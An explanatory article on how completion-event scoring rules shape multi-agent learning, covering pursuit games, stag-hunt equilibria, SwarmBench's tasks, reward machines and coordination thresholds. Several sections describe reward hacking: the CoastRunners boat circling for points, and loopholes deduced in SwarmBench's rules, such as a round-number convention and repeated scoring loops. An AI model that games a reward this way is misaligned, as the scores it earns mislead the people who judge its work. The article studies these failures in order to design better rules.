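# Rewarding completion events in multi-agent tasks: how scoring rules shape group behaviour

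## What it means to reward completion events

In the pursuit problem, a standard test of teamwork among software agents, several hunters move over a grid and try to trap a moving prey. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the hunters one point whenever each of the four squares next to the prey (above, below, left and right) holds a hunter or a wall. If hunters fill three of those squares but the fourth is open, they earn nothing. After each capture, the prey reappears somewhere else and the hunt restarts. A team's score is the number of captures it has made when time runs out.

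A capture of this sort is a completion event, meaning a condition on a task's state or recent history that a program can check and that marks something as finished. In other tasks, the event is a delivery, or a moment when every member of a group is in the same state. Scoring rules based on these events are short, but a group that learns from one adapts to the rule as written. The group's eventual behaviour depends on how many hunters a capture requires, which of them get the point and what else they can earn on the way.

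### Agents, rewards and returns

Each hunter is an agent, something that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. In *Pursuit*, a version of the hunt from the PettingZoo software library, eight pursuers chase thirty evaders on a 16-by-16 grid. At every step, each pursuer observes the 7-by-7 block of squares around it and chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to stay. The run, or episode, ends when the pursuers have caught every evader or after 500 steps.

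A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes, often by assigning a probability to each action. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a policy by trial and error. After each step, the agent receives a number, called the reward, but isn't told which action was correct. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions leading to high reward become more likely.

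What the algorithm tries to raise is the total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. This total is the discounted return. For agent $i$ it is

$$G_i = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_{i,t}$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the agent's reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used 0.99 as their default. At that setting a point 69 steps away is worth about half a point now. Since chance plays a part in most tasks, the algorithm works on the expected value of $G_i$, its average over many possible runs.

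With a single agent, the next state of the world depends on the present state, the agent's action and chance. A Markov game extends this to several agents that act simultaneously. Their joint action sets the probabilities for the next state, and each agent has its own reward and often only a partial view. A hunter's return therefore depends on the other agents' policies as well as its own. For example, waiting on the prey's left side works only if three other hunters close in on the remaining sides. While the whole group is learning, the other agents' policies also keep changing.

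### Reward, score and objective

People often use "reward", "score" and "goal" interchangeably. They are easy to confuse in a hunting game, where all three seem to mean catching prey.

The event score is the running total of points for completion events. For the hunt it is a sum of indicators, terms that equal 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it does not:

$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{p} \mathbf{1}\{\text{hunters or walls block all four sides of prey } p \text{ at step } t\}$$

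Here $T$ is the length of the episode. Moving or removing the prey after a capture keeps the same capture from scoring again on the next step.

The training reward is the number the learning algorithm tries to increase, and it may include more than captures. In PettingZoo's version, each surrounding pursuer gets 5 for a capture, but a pursuer also gets 0.01 for touching an evader and, in the listed settings, loses 0.1 at every step. If two teams both catch all thirty evaders, one in 200 steps and the other in 400, their event scores are identical, but the time penalty alone leaves each pursuer on the slower team 20 points behind, the equivalent of four captures (arithmetic from the settings, not a reported result). *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar reward, which combines a capture term containing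 a yes-or-no indicator with a time penalty and a reward for getting closer to the nearest prey.

Discounting makes the training objective differ from the event score even when the designer sets the reward to exactly one point per capture. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, one capture at step 10 adds about 0.90 to the return measured from the start, while ten captures at step 300 add about 0.49 in total. The second outcome has ten times the event score but a lower return. This calculation applies to any event score that counts early and late completions equally.

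The intended objective is what the designer wants the group to achieve. In the pursuit problem, it might be a team that can contain an evasive target when no member sees the whole map. The program itself doesn't contain this objective. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) quotes a common starting assumption in the field, called the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be expressed as the maximisation of a summed reward. Even if this is true, the reward a designer has actually written may still be the wrong one.

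A task can also have a score but no training reward. Ruan and colleagues used language models with no training on the task to control the hunters, so the number of captures measured the teams' performance but was not used to train the models.

### Why designers count finished things

A task can instead be scored on partial progress. In another task from the same benchmark, agents arrange themselves into a target shape, and the score is the largest reduction so far in the distance between their formation and the target. A hunt could also be scored on progress, for example with a quarter of a point for each blocked side, but someone would have to justify that scoring. A team that holds three sides for a minute may not be better than one that holds two and is about to close the others.

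An event score avoids that argument because two observers will agree on how many of the four squares are occupied. A program can also check the squares with very little computation. Devidze calls a binary reward, one paid only when a task meets its completion criteria, the easiest kind to specify. *Aquarium* (2024), a framework for predator-prey experiments, gives a second reason to reward events. Its predators earn a reward only for a catch, and its designers say this ensures that they introduce no behavioural bias.

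That claim is only partly true. Rewarding only catches doesn't favour one route to the prey over another, but the way the event reward is shared can still put pressure on behaviour. *Aquarium* can split the reward equally among the predators near the catch, so a predator with no others nearby keeps all of it.

The drawback of a bare event reward is that it is sparse, meaning zero at almost every step. A calculation for an idealised grid illustrates this. If eight hunters are placed at random on separate squares of a 16-by-16 grid, with one prey away from the edges, the chance that at least one hunter is next to the prey is about 12 per cent. The chance that hunters fill all four neighbouring squares is about one in 2.5 million. If random movement kept the hunters about that well scattered, they would surround the prey for roughly one step in every 5,000 episodes of 500 steps. Until that step,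 an algorithm that learns only from reward has nothing to learn from. Devidze describes the same difficulty more generally. He notes that an agent that receives no reward keeps acting more or less at random, and that when a reward does come at the end of a long sequence, the agent cannot easily tell which of its actions earned it. He concludes that learning from such a reward in a practical amount of time is often impossible.

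In *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017), three predators chase two prey on a grid whose edges join up, so there are no corners to trap prey in. The researchers assume that rewarding only the number of prey caught will fail against competent prey. This assumption is reasonable and consistent with the rough numbers above, but it depends heavily on how hard the event is to reach by accident. If one agent can trigger the event alone, random wandering may be enough to get learning started.

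An event score also doesn't show how close agents came to completing the event, which is a problem even when no model is being trained. In one of Ruan and colleagues' tasks, agents score only by escaping through an exit after pushing a heavy block out of the way. Of thirteen language models, all from 2025 or earlier, only two averaged above zero. Among the other eleven, some teams may have almost moved the block while others never found it, but both would have scored zero.

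The count also doesn't show how an event came about. In the pursuit task, walls can stand in for hunters, so two agents who happen upon a prey in a corner earn the same point as four who close in on it across open ground. Leibo and colleagues found something comparable in Wolfpack, a game in which two learning wolves chase a prey and earn more when both are near at the capture. Some wolves learned to find each other first and then hunt as a pair, while others learned to find the prey first and wait beside it for a partner, and both routes ended in the same event. The researchers recorded the reward, but they judged whether the wolves were hunting together by the average number present at each capture.

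### When the score rises and the task stays undone

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many authors call it reward hacking. A clear early example involves a single agent in a much simpler system than today's.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand the aim as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that this score would reflect success in the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they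 reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players.

Each hit on a target counts as a completion event because a program can check it and nobody could dispute it. All of the agent's points were valid, and anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that it raced better than people do. Event scores are attractive mainly because events are easy to verify, but that did not prevent the problem here. The scoring failed because the agent could hit targets over and over without getting any closer to the finish line.

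Accounts of the case differ on the role of the targets. Krakovna and colleagues describe them as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. In OpenAI's own account, the targets are simply how the game keeps score. The difference matters for the diagnosis because, in OpenAI's version, the researchers chose a convenient count and trusted it, so the failure did not come from adding a bad extra reward to a sound measure.

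Devidze gives a hypothetical case, taken from a standard textbook, that is closer to the deliveries and captures of multi-agent tasks. A robot rewarded for collecting rubbish learns to make more rubbish to collect, so the floor gets no cleaner even though the count of rubbish collected is accurate.

Partial-progress scores are not necessarily safer. Krakovna and colleagues also describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and whose reward increased with the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. They blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, and add that a better algorithm is more likely to find an intricate solution that the designer did not intend. Whether the result counts as a failure depends on the purpose. A researcher testing whether an algorithm can raise a given score would count the circling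 boat as a success.

### When the score is right and the group still falls short

Groups have a further problem that the boat did not. Even if the event score matches the intended objective perfectly, the agents may settle on behaviour that earns little, because none of them can improve the result alone.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no single agent gains by changing its own. A game can have several, some much worse than others for everyone. The usual illustration is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each decide whether to go after large game together or small game alone. Leibo and colleagues give it these payoffs, with the first hunter's listed first:

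| | Second hunter joins | Second hunter goes alone |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter joins** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunter goes alone** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both hunters join, neither gains by leaving, since the one who left would get 3 instead of 4. If both go alone, neither gains by switching, since a hunter who tries to join an absent partner gets 0 instead of 1. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, but the pair earns a total of 8 when both join and 2 when both go alone.

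Which choice is better for a hunter who is unsure of the other? Let $p$ be the probability that the partner joins. Joining yields $4p$ on average. Going alone yields $3p + 1(1-p)$, or $1 + 2p$. Joining is the better choice when

$$4p > 1 + 2p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At exactly one half the two choices are equal, and below it a hunter who cares only about its own average payoff should go alone, although both hunters would prefer to hunt together. Leibo and colleagues call this motive for going alone fear, to distinguish it from greed, the wish to take advantage of a partner who cooperates. This table gives no incentive for greed, because a hunter gets 3 for leaving a willing partner and 4 for staying.

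Learning makes the condition harder to meet. Early in training, agents act almost at random, and a joint hunt takes many well-matched moves in a row, so a partner is unlikely to turn up. Hunting alone then earns more reward, and as each agent shifts towards it, the other has less reason to join. Leibo and colleagues add that in Wolfpack the lone-wolf policy is also easier to learn, since it need not depend on the partner's position. When they paired trained wolves and tabulated the results, only some versions of Wolfpack had stag-hunt payoffs. In others, a wolf did better by exploiting a cooperative partner than by cooperating with it.

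Under a bare event score, two hunters get one point each if both join and nothing otherwise. If the other hunter joins with probability $p$, joining yields $p$ on average and staying away yields 0, so joining is better whenever $p$ is above 0, and the one-half condition no longer applies. Both staying away is still an equilibrium, because neither hunter gains by joining alone, and a pair that never joins together gets no reward to learn from. Joining becomes risky again if the designer adds a reward that a hunter can earn alone or a penalty for a failed attempt.

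## Writing the condition that scores a point

A bare event score depends entirely on the condition that triggers a point, and a small change to that condition's wording can determine whether a team hunts, waits or stands still. The hunting task described above comes from SwarmBench, a benchmark by Ruan and colleagues that gives groups of language-model agents five tasks on a grid: capturing prey, synchronising lights, delivering food, pushing a block out of an exit and forming a shape. Each scoring rule is short enough to examine line by line.

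The tasks share most of their setting. An agent sees the 5-by-5 block of squares around it. Each round, it chooses an action and may send an anonymous message of up to 120 characters to agents nearby. All agents act at the same moment, and the published results cover 100 rounds. (A newer benchmark has the same name but a different subject: *SwarmBench* (2026) tests models as orchestrators, agents that split a task and assign the parts to other agents.)

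Ruan and colleagues did not train the models on these scores, so nothing pushed the models towards loopholes. But the researchers plan to use the tasks for reinforcement learning, which would reinforce any loophole the agents found. The exploits below are deductions from the rules, not behaviour the researchers observed.

### Captures at a wall

Walls count as blockers, so a capture takes four hunters in the open, three beside a straight wall and two in a corner.

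The prey's movement partly offsets this. The prey can move two squares per round, while a hunter moves one. Its program looks at every two-step path over empty squares and picks the one whose end point $(x,y)$ has the lowest value of

$$H(x,y) = N_{\text{agents}} + 0.9\,N_{\text{walls}}$$

where the two counts cover an 8-by-8 block around the end point. A long straight wall inside that block contributes eight squares, which adds 7.2. A prey in the open will therefore come within range of a wall only if its other destinations have at least eight more hunters around them, or if hunters physically block the other paths. The example runs show twelve agents, so driving the prey to the edge would take most of the team.

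The offset is uneven, however. If walls line the edge of the map, a corner adds between about 8 and 10 to the count, depending on how the program centres the block. That is only slightly worse for the prey than a straight wall, but the team needs one fewer hunter there. The formula also treats a wall one square away the same as a wall three squares away, so once the prey is near a wall, the count does not discourage it from moving right up against the wall. A designer could refuse to count captures with fewer than three hunters or, more mildly, leave the score alone and log how many hunters took part in each capture.

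After a capture, the program draws several random empty squares and puts the prey on the one with the lowest $H$. This reset keeps one capture from scoring again, and it also affects where hunters should be. The prey tends to reappear far from any crowd, so a team that sends all twelve members after it faces a long walk after each capture. If some members stay spread out, one of them may already be close. Hunters might also leave one region empty and wait just outside the range of the count. This would work better if the program drew more candidate squares, because a larger draw is more likely to include the empty region.

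### Agreeing, then agreeing on the opposite

In the synchronisation task, each agent has a light that it can switch on or off. The group scores a point when two conditions hold at once:

1. Every agent's light is in the same state.
2. That state differs from the one for which the group last scored.

The task depends on the second condition. If the rule contained only the first, a group that reached agreement in round 10 and then did nothing would score in that round and in each of the 90 rounds after it, for 91 points out of a possible 100. Under the actual rule, the same group gets 1 point. To reach 91, all its members would have to switch together in every remaining round.

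In one published result, teams run by Claude 3.5 Haiku scored exactly one point in each of their five runs. This means that in each run they got all the lights into one state but never afterwards got them all into the opposite state. If any of those teams left their lights alone after agreeing, a rule without the second condition could have given them a very high score.

The full rule still allows a shortcut. Every agent's prompt includes the current round number, so all agents could follow a convention that lights are on in even rounds and off in odd ones. Agents with the wrong light would correct it in the first round, and everyone would then switch every round. The group would score about 100 points without anyone looking at a neighbour or sending a message. Ruan and colleagues designed the task to assess how a group forms a consensus from local cues and communication, which this convention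 would make unnecessary. Separate agents would first have to settle on the convention, but an algorithm that trains one policy for all of them would supply it automatically.

Removing the round number would make the first agreement hard again, since random switching seldom brings a whole group into one state. But once a group has agreed, it could still earn every later point by switching blindly each round. A rule that awarded points only for switching after a few agents saw a signal at an unpredictable time would come closer to testing whether information spreads through the group.

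### Deliveries and what an agent carries

In the foraging task, an agent next to the food source can pick up an item if it isn't already carrying one. If it drops the item next to the nest, the team scores a point. The agent can get another item only at the food source, so it can't score again by staying at the nest and repeating the drop action.

The rule awards points for completed trips, regardless of who makes them or how the team divides the work, so one agent working alone could earn every point. Ruan and colleagues tested teams of 8, 12 and 16 agents run by Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that larger teams did worse at foraging, probably because the agents got in each other's way. In such a setting, the number of deliveries may depend more on how well agents avoid congestion than on whether they share out tasks.

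The rule also depends on the map. If the generator placed the food and the nest so close that one square touched both, an agent on that square could pick up food and drop it without moving, scoring a point every two rounds. A minimum distance between the two would prevent this.

### Leaving while others still push

The transport task begins with a block of weight 5 filling the only exit. An agent weighs 1 and pushes with a force of 2, and a group of objects moves if the total force on it is at least its total weight. For $n$ agents pushing together,

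$$2n \ge n + 5, \quad \text{so } n \ge 5.$$

The agents' instructions include this threshold and a plan to find the block, have five agents push it out and then escape. But the score counts only the escape. An agent that gets outside the map in round $t$ of $T$ earns $(T-t)/T$, which for a 100-round game is 0.58 in round 42 and 0.18 in round 82. In round 100 it is zero, so a team that clears the exit in the last round scores the same as one that never found the block.

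While the block fills the exit, nobody can leave and every agent has a reason to push. A problem arises if the block shifts far enough to let some agents out while others still need it moved. Suppose a gap opens in round 50 for eight of twelve agents. The other four can get out only if five agents push for another ten rounds, so they need help from one of the eight.

| What the team does | Team score |
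|---|---|
| Eight leave in round 50, four never get out | 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 |
| All twelve stay until round 60 and then leave | 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 |
| Seven leave in round 50, one stays to help push, and the last five leave in round 60 | 7 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.4 = 5.5 |

The team does best if one agent volunteers, but the volunteer loses 0.1 of a point. An agent acting only for its own escape should therefore leave. Agents acting for the team's total will stay unless the extra push would take more than 40 rounds, in which case the total would be higher if the eight left and abandoned the other four. A designer who wants everyone out could award no points until the last agent escapes. That would remove the reward for leaving early, but it would also make an already rare scoring event rarer.

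### Scoring the best progress so far

The shape-forming task, which SwarmBench calls flocking, works differently. At every step, the program measures how far the agents are from the target shape. It tries many positions for the shape on the grid, and for each one it pairs agents with points of the shape so that the total distance is as small as possible. The lowest total is the current distance $d_t$. The score is then

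$$\text{score} \leftarrow \max(\text{score},\; d_0 - d_t)$$

where $d_0$ is the distance at the start. If a team begins at 20, closes to 12, drifts back to 18 and returns to 12, it has 8 points when it first reaches 12 and still has 8 at the end. Ground that it loses and regains doesn't count twice.

All thirteen models in the study scored points on the flocking task, with averages from 2.70 to 9.40, so it distinguishes between weak teams that would all score zero on the transport task. But part of a flocking score may be luck. Agents that wander at random for 100 rounds will sometimes be closer to the target shape than they were at the start, and the rule scores their best moment. The rule also gives the same score to a team that holds a good formation and a team that passes through one and scatters. A flocking score needs to be compared with the score from random movement before it can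 count as evidence of coordination. The comparison matters less for pursuit, because hunters moving at random would almost never surround the prey in the open.

### Checking a rule for loops

Most of these rules would fail badly without some kind of reset. A designer can look for such failures by searching for loops. A loop is a sequence of steps that returns the world, and anything the rule keeps in memory, to an earlier state. If a group can complete a loop once, it can repeat it until time runs out. What matters is therefore the rate at which it pays:

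$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{points earned in one loop}}{\text{steps in one loop}}$$

Suppose a delivery scores 10 points and takes 20 steps, so an agent making real deliveries earns 0.5 points per step. If the agent can score again by lifting a delivered item and dropping it every 2 steps, it earns 5 points per step. Over 500 steps, it would earn 2,500 points from this loop, compared with 250 from real deliveries. The circling boat described earlier used a similar loop.

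The designer has to change the loop itself. For example, the item could disappear on delivery, each item could score only once, or lifting a delivered item could deduct the 10 points it earned, which would make the loop's net score zero. Cutting the delivery reward to 1 point doesn't help, because both rates fall by the same factor, and neither does a penalty per step, because it lowers both rates by the same amount.

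The same check can be run on SwarmBench by imagining each rule without its safeguard. The rates below are calculations from the rules.

| Task | Loop without the safeguard | Points per round | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Stay around the trapped prey | 1 | The prey reappears elsewhere |
| Synchronisation | Leave all lights as they are | 1 | The next point needs the opposite state |
| Delivery | Drop at the nest repeatedly | Up to 1 per agent | A drop leaves the agent empty-handed |
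| Transport | Stay outside the map | Up to 1 per agent | Each agent scores one escape |
| Flocking | Leave the shape and return | Depends on the distance | Only a new best adds points |

It's safer to aim for loops that earn nothing than for loops that earn less than skilled work. Early in training, a group may need 400 steps for one 10-point delivery, which is 0.025 points per step. A loop that earns 0.1 points per step is worse than an expert group's 0.5, but it earns four times what the unskilled group gets from deliveries, so the group may settle into the loop before it becomes skilled.

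Loops are also harder to spot in groups, because no single agent has to complete the whole loop. One agent could carry items out of the delivery zone while another carries them back in, and the second agent's record would show only successful deliveries. The designer has to check the team's combined actions, and this check covers only the loops that someone has thought of.

### Drawing the rule as a small machine

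A rule with memory is easier to check when its memory is written out. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, offer a format for this. A reward machine is a small diagram made up of states and arrows. Each state records a stage of the task, and each arrow has an event that triggers it and a reward that it pays. In its simple form, the machine has

- a finite set of states $U$, with a starting state $u_0$;
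- a set $F$ of final states, which is empty for a task that never ends;
- a function $\delta_u$ that gives the next state from the current state and the events that have just occurred;
- a function $\delta_r$ that gives the reward for that step.

A separate piece of code, the labelling function, detects which events have occurred in the environment. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' main example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to a "has coffee" state when the agent picks up the coffee. Reaching the office in the "has coffee" state gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while stepping on a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward.

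The synchronisation rule needs three states, one for each possible answer to the question of which agreement last scored. Assuming that the first agreement of either kind counts, the machine is:

| Last scored state | All lights on | All lights off | Lights mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 point, go to "on" | 1 point, go to "off" | 0, stay |
| On | 0, stay | 1 point, go to "off" | 0, stay |
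| Off | 1 point, go to "on" | 0, stay | 0, stay |

After the first point, the only way to keep scoring is to go back and forth:

$$\text{on} \xrightarrow{\;\text{all off},\ 1\;} \text{off} \xrightarrow{\;\text{all on},\ 1\;} \text{on}$$

This loop earns 2 points for two collective switches. If the designer drops the second condition, the three states collapse into one, with an arrow that leads back to the same state and adds a point whenever all lights match. A group whose lights already match then scores every round by doing nothing. This flaw is easier to see on the diagram than in a sentence of instructions. The diagram doesn't show how many steps each event takes, so the designer still has to work that out from the environment.

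Writing the memory down also makes clear that an agent needs to know more than which lights are on. When all lights are on, a group may earn a point or nothing, depending on what it last scored for. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore let the agent choose its action based on both the state of the environment and the state of the machine. SwarmBench agents don't get the machine state. By default, their prompts contain only the last five rounds of observations, so a group that takes longer than that to switch may lose track of which agreement it needs next.

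The machine can also speed up learning. Because the algorithm has the whole diagram, it can work out after each step what reward the agent would have received in every other machine state. An agent that reaches the office without coffee gets no reward, but it can still learn the route for later. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that this method finds an optimal policy in small problems if the agent tries every action in every situation often enough. They also tested a method that learns a separate skill for each arrow, but warn that it can settle on a worse plan. It sends the agent to the nearest coffee machine, even if one further away would make the whole trip shorter. They also use the reward machine to generate intermediate rewards that don't change which policy is best.

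A reward machine has finite memory, so it can't count without limit. It can represent "reward each of these ten items once", but not "reward each item once" if items keep arriving forever. The transport rule is awkward because its reward falls every round, so a simple machine would need a separate state for each round. Toro Icarte and colleagues' general version avoids this by letting each state output a reward function, which could depend on the round number.

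### Splitting a team's machine among its members

A team's reward machine can be large, and most of it may be irrelevant to any one agent. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) splits the machine into smaller ones. In one of its tasks, three agents must work together to get agent 1 to a goal. Agent 1 presses a yellow button, which lets agent 2 reach a green button. The green button lets agent 3 join agent 2 at a red button, which works only if two agents stand on it together. The red button clears agent 1's way to the goal, and the team gets its single point when agent 1 arrives.

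To build an agent's own machine, the designer lists the events the agent needs to know about. The method removes all other events and merges the states they connected. The first agent's task is then to press yellow, wait until red is pressed, and go to the goal. Everything the other two agents do at the red button becomes a single waiting state.

Some splits are wrong. If the designer leaves the yellow button off the first agent's list, that agent's machine no longer includes the button press, and the second agent is stuck. A program can catch this error by recombining the small machines and testing whether the result matches the original. Neary and colleagues prove that if they match, and if agents confirm shared events with each other before moving on, the team completes its task exactly when every agent completes its own part.

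They then train each agent alone. When an agent reaches a point where it needs its teammates, the simulator treats them as ready with probability 0.3 at each step. An agent waiting at the red button therefore gets a simulated partner after three or four steps on average. This avoids the problem described earlier, in which no agent goes to the meeting place because no other agent does. In a task where ten agents had to meet at one spot before going to separate goals, the method quickly learned a successful policy, while two comparison methods failed within the allowed training time. With only two agents, one comparison method did slightly better.

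The approach assumes that each agent's movements don't physically affect the others, which rules out tasks like transport, where agents push the block and each other. It would also bring little benefit in synchronisation, because every agent needs information about both events and so would get a copy of the full team machine.

Neary and colleagues reward the whole team for one shared success. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)* (2024) defines a machine that gives each player a separate reward at every step, to steer the group towards a better equilibrium. The paper subtracts these rewards from the group's overall payoff, so an improvement counts only if it exceeds the rewards used to achieve it.

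### What the 2025 results can support

Ruan and colleagues ran each of their thirteen models five times per task. The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations. The scores date from 2025, so they are not a guide to what current models can do.

| Task | Highest average | Second highest | Models above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | o4-mini, 9.60 ± 0.49 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.80 ± 1.60 | 13 |
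| Synchronisation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12.60 ± 9.62 | DeepSeek-V3, 4.00 ± 1.41 | 13 |
| Delivery | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5.80 ± 4.35 | o4-mini, 4.80 ± 2.64 | 11 |
| Flocking | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 9.40 ± 0.80 | o4-mini, 8.90 ± 1.83 | 13 |
| Transport | DeepSeek-R1, 0.71 ± 1.42 | o4-mini, 0.52 ± 1.04 | 2 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in synchronisation with an average of 12.6 points, but its runs varied so much that the standard error was nearly 5 points. Five runs aren't enough to be confident that it was three times as good as DeepSeek-V3. The round-number convention would earn about 100 points, so the Sonnet teams can't have been following it consistently.

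The transport figures are weaker than they look. In both non-zero entries, the standard deviation is twice the average. Suppose a team scores $x$ in one run and zero in the other four. Its average is $x/5$, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{x^2}{5} - \left(\frac{x}{5}\right)^2} = \frac{2x}{5}$$

which is exactly twice the average. For five scores that can't be negative, no other pattern gives a ratio that high. (The formula divides by the number of runs, and other entries in the results fit that choice.) DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini therefore very probably succeeded once each, with about 3.55 and 2.60 points. That makes two successful runs out of 65, which is too few to rank the two models against each other or to place either above the other eleven with any confidence.

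In a published log from one run, an agent directly below part of the block announced in round 62 that it was pushing the block left and that five agents were confirmed. Under the physics rules, an agent must be to the right of an object to push it left. The agents in that exchange had found the block, knew they needed five and were trying to organise themselves, but at least one was pushing from the wrong place.

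More recent results support the idea that these rules reward different abilities. In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy, shared by all agents, to imitate a teacher model's decisions and tested it on three of the tasks. They also ran a version in which agents couldn't send messages.

| Agents | Capture, *Waggle* | Capture, no messages | Synchronisation, *Waggle* | Synchronisation, no messages |
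|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.90 | 1.71 | 5.80 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 2.64 | 1.30 | 5.00 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 8.23 | 7.00 | 4.20 | 0.00 |

Without messages, synchronisation nearly disappeared, while teams of 64 still made seven captures on average. One likely reason is that with so many hunters on the grid, some often end up beside the prey without any plan, and an accidental capture still counts. Synchronisation gets harder with more agents because a single wrong light cancels the point. The scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025 because the group sizes and communication methods differ. Zou and colleagues also trained their policy on a teacher's decisions rather than on the event score, so their results don't test whether direct training on these rules would lead agents to exploit the loopholes.

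## Requiring several agents to act at once

A threshold is the number of agents that must act together for an event to count. The synchronisation task requires unanimity, meaning that all agents must act together, so one wrong light cancels the point for the whole group. Pursuit is more lenient, since four hunters can make a capture in the open whatever the other eight are doing. Changing a threshold means editing one number in the rule, but it can determine whether a team ever scores and whether its members learn anything.

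### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose twelve agents each choose "on" or "off" by tossing a coin. There are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ equally likely patterns, and in two of them everyone agrees:

$$P(\text{all 12 agree}) = \frac{2}{4096} = \frac{1}{2048}$$

If ten matching lights are enough, patterns with one or two dissenters count as well. There are 12 ways to pick one dissenter and 66 ways to pick two, so

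$$P(\text{at least 10 agree}) = \frac{2\,(1 + 12 + 66)}{4096} = \frac{158}{4096} \approx 3.9\%$$

An untrained group would meet the lower threshold 79 times as often as it would reach unanimity. Over 100 rounds, it would meet the lower threshold about four times on average, but would have only about a 5 per cent chance of reaching unanimity at least once.

The threshold still matters when the agents are good at the task. If each agent does its part 95 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all twelve succeed together with probability $0.95^{12}$, or about 54 per cent. The table gives both calculations for several thresholds.

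| Agents that must match | Agreement by coin toss | Success if each agent is 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0.05% | 54% |
| 11 of 12 | 0.6% | 88% |
| 10 of 12 | 3.9% | 98% |
| 9 of 12 | 14.6% | 99.8% |

For a unanimous event to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each agent would have to be about 99.6 per cent reliable. A team that fails half the time may therefore consist of agents that rarely make mistakes. This reasoning makes the strong assumption that agents fail independently. Agents that run the same policy and see similar things may all fail in the same rounds, which would bring the team's success rate closer to 95 per cent.

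### When one agent's action makes a difference

To learn from trial and error, an agent needs its reward to change when its action changes. If the event needs $k$ of $n$ agents, one agent's choice affects the outcome only when exactly $k-1$ of the others are already in place. With fewer, the event fails whatever the agent does, and with more, it succeeds anyway. If each of the others is in place with probability $p$, independently, the chance that the agent's choice matters is

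$$\binom{n-1}{k-1}\,p^{\,k-1}(1-p)^{\,n-k}$$

Suppose the rule requires at least $k$ of the twelve lights to be on. If the other eleven agents set their lights by coin toss, one agent's light decides the outcome in about 2.7 per cent of rounds when $k$ is 10, but in only one round in 2,048 when $k$ is 12.

A coin toss overstates an untrained agent's chance of acting correctly, because most tasks offer far more wrong actions than right ones. Suppose six robots must meet at one spot, and each goes there by chance in 10 per cent of steps. A robot that goes to the right place will find the other five there about once in 100,000 steps. Otherwise, going there earns the same zero as going anywhere else. If the scoring rule also penalises fuel use, going there earns less than standing still, so the algorithm will train the robot not to go.

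*Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems* (Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer, 2019) calls this a "causality dilemma" because each agent can learn only if the others already do the right thing, which they too must learn.

### Everyone or no one

Even agents that understand the rule perfectly can get stuck. Suppose an event pays each agent 1, taking part costs $c$ (less than 1), and all $n$ agents are needed. When everyone takes part, each earns $1-c$, and an agent that drops out gets 0. When nobody takes part, each earns 0, and a lone volunteer gets $-c$. Neither situation gives any single agent a reason to change, so both are equilibria, as in the two-person stag hunt. An agent that expects each of the others to join with probability $q$ should join only if

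$$q^{\,n-1} > c$$

With a large group, $q^{n-1}$ is small unless $q$ is very close to 1.

A lower threshold also changes the good equilibrium. If ten of twelve agents are enough and all twelve take part, any one of them can leave and save $c$, and the event still happens. In the stable outcome, exactly ten take part, and the group has to settle which two stay out.

Economists have tested the unanimous case on people. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil put students in groups of 14 to 16 and had each one privately choose a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. The lowest number in the group determined how well everyone did. A student who chose $e_i$ earned, in dollars,

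$$0.60 + 0.20\,\min(e_1, \dots, e_n) - 0.10\,e_i$$

If everyone chose 7, each earned \$1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned \$0.70. Any number is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it. Going higher than the others costs 10 cents per unit and gains nothing, while going one lower saves 10 cents but loses 20.

Seven groups of students played ten rounds and learned the lowest number chosen in their group after each one. In the first round, about 31 per cent of students chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. But one cautious student was enough to lower the minimum, and the others adjusted to it. By the last round, 72 per cent chose 1, and the minimum was 1 in all seven groups. When students played in fixed pairs, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7.

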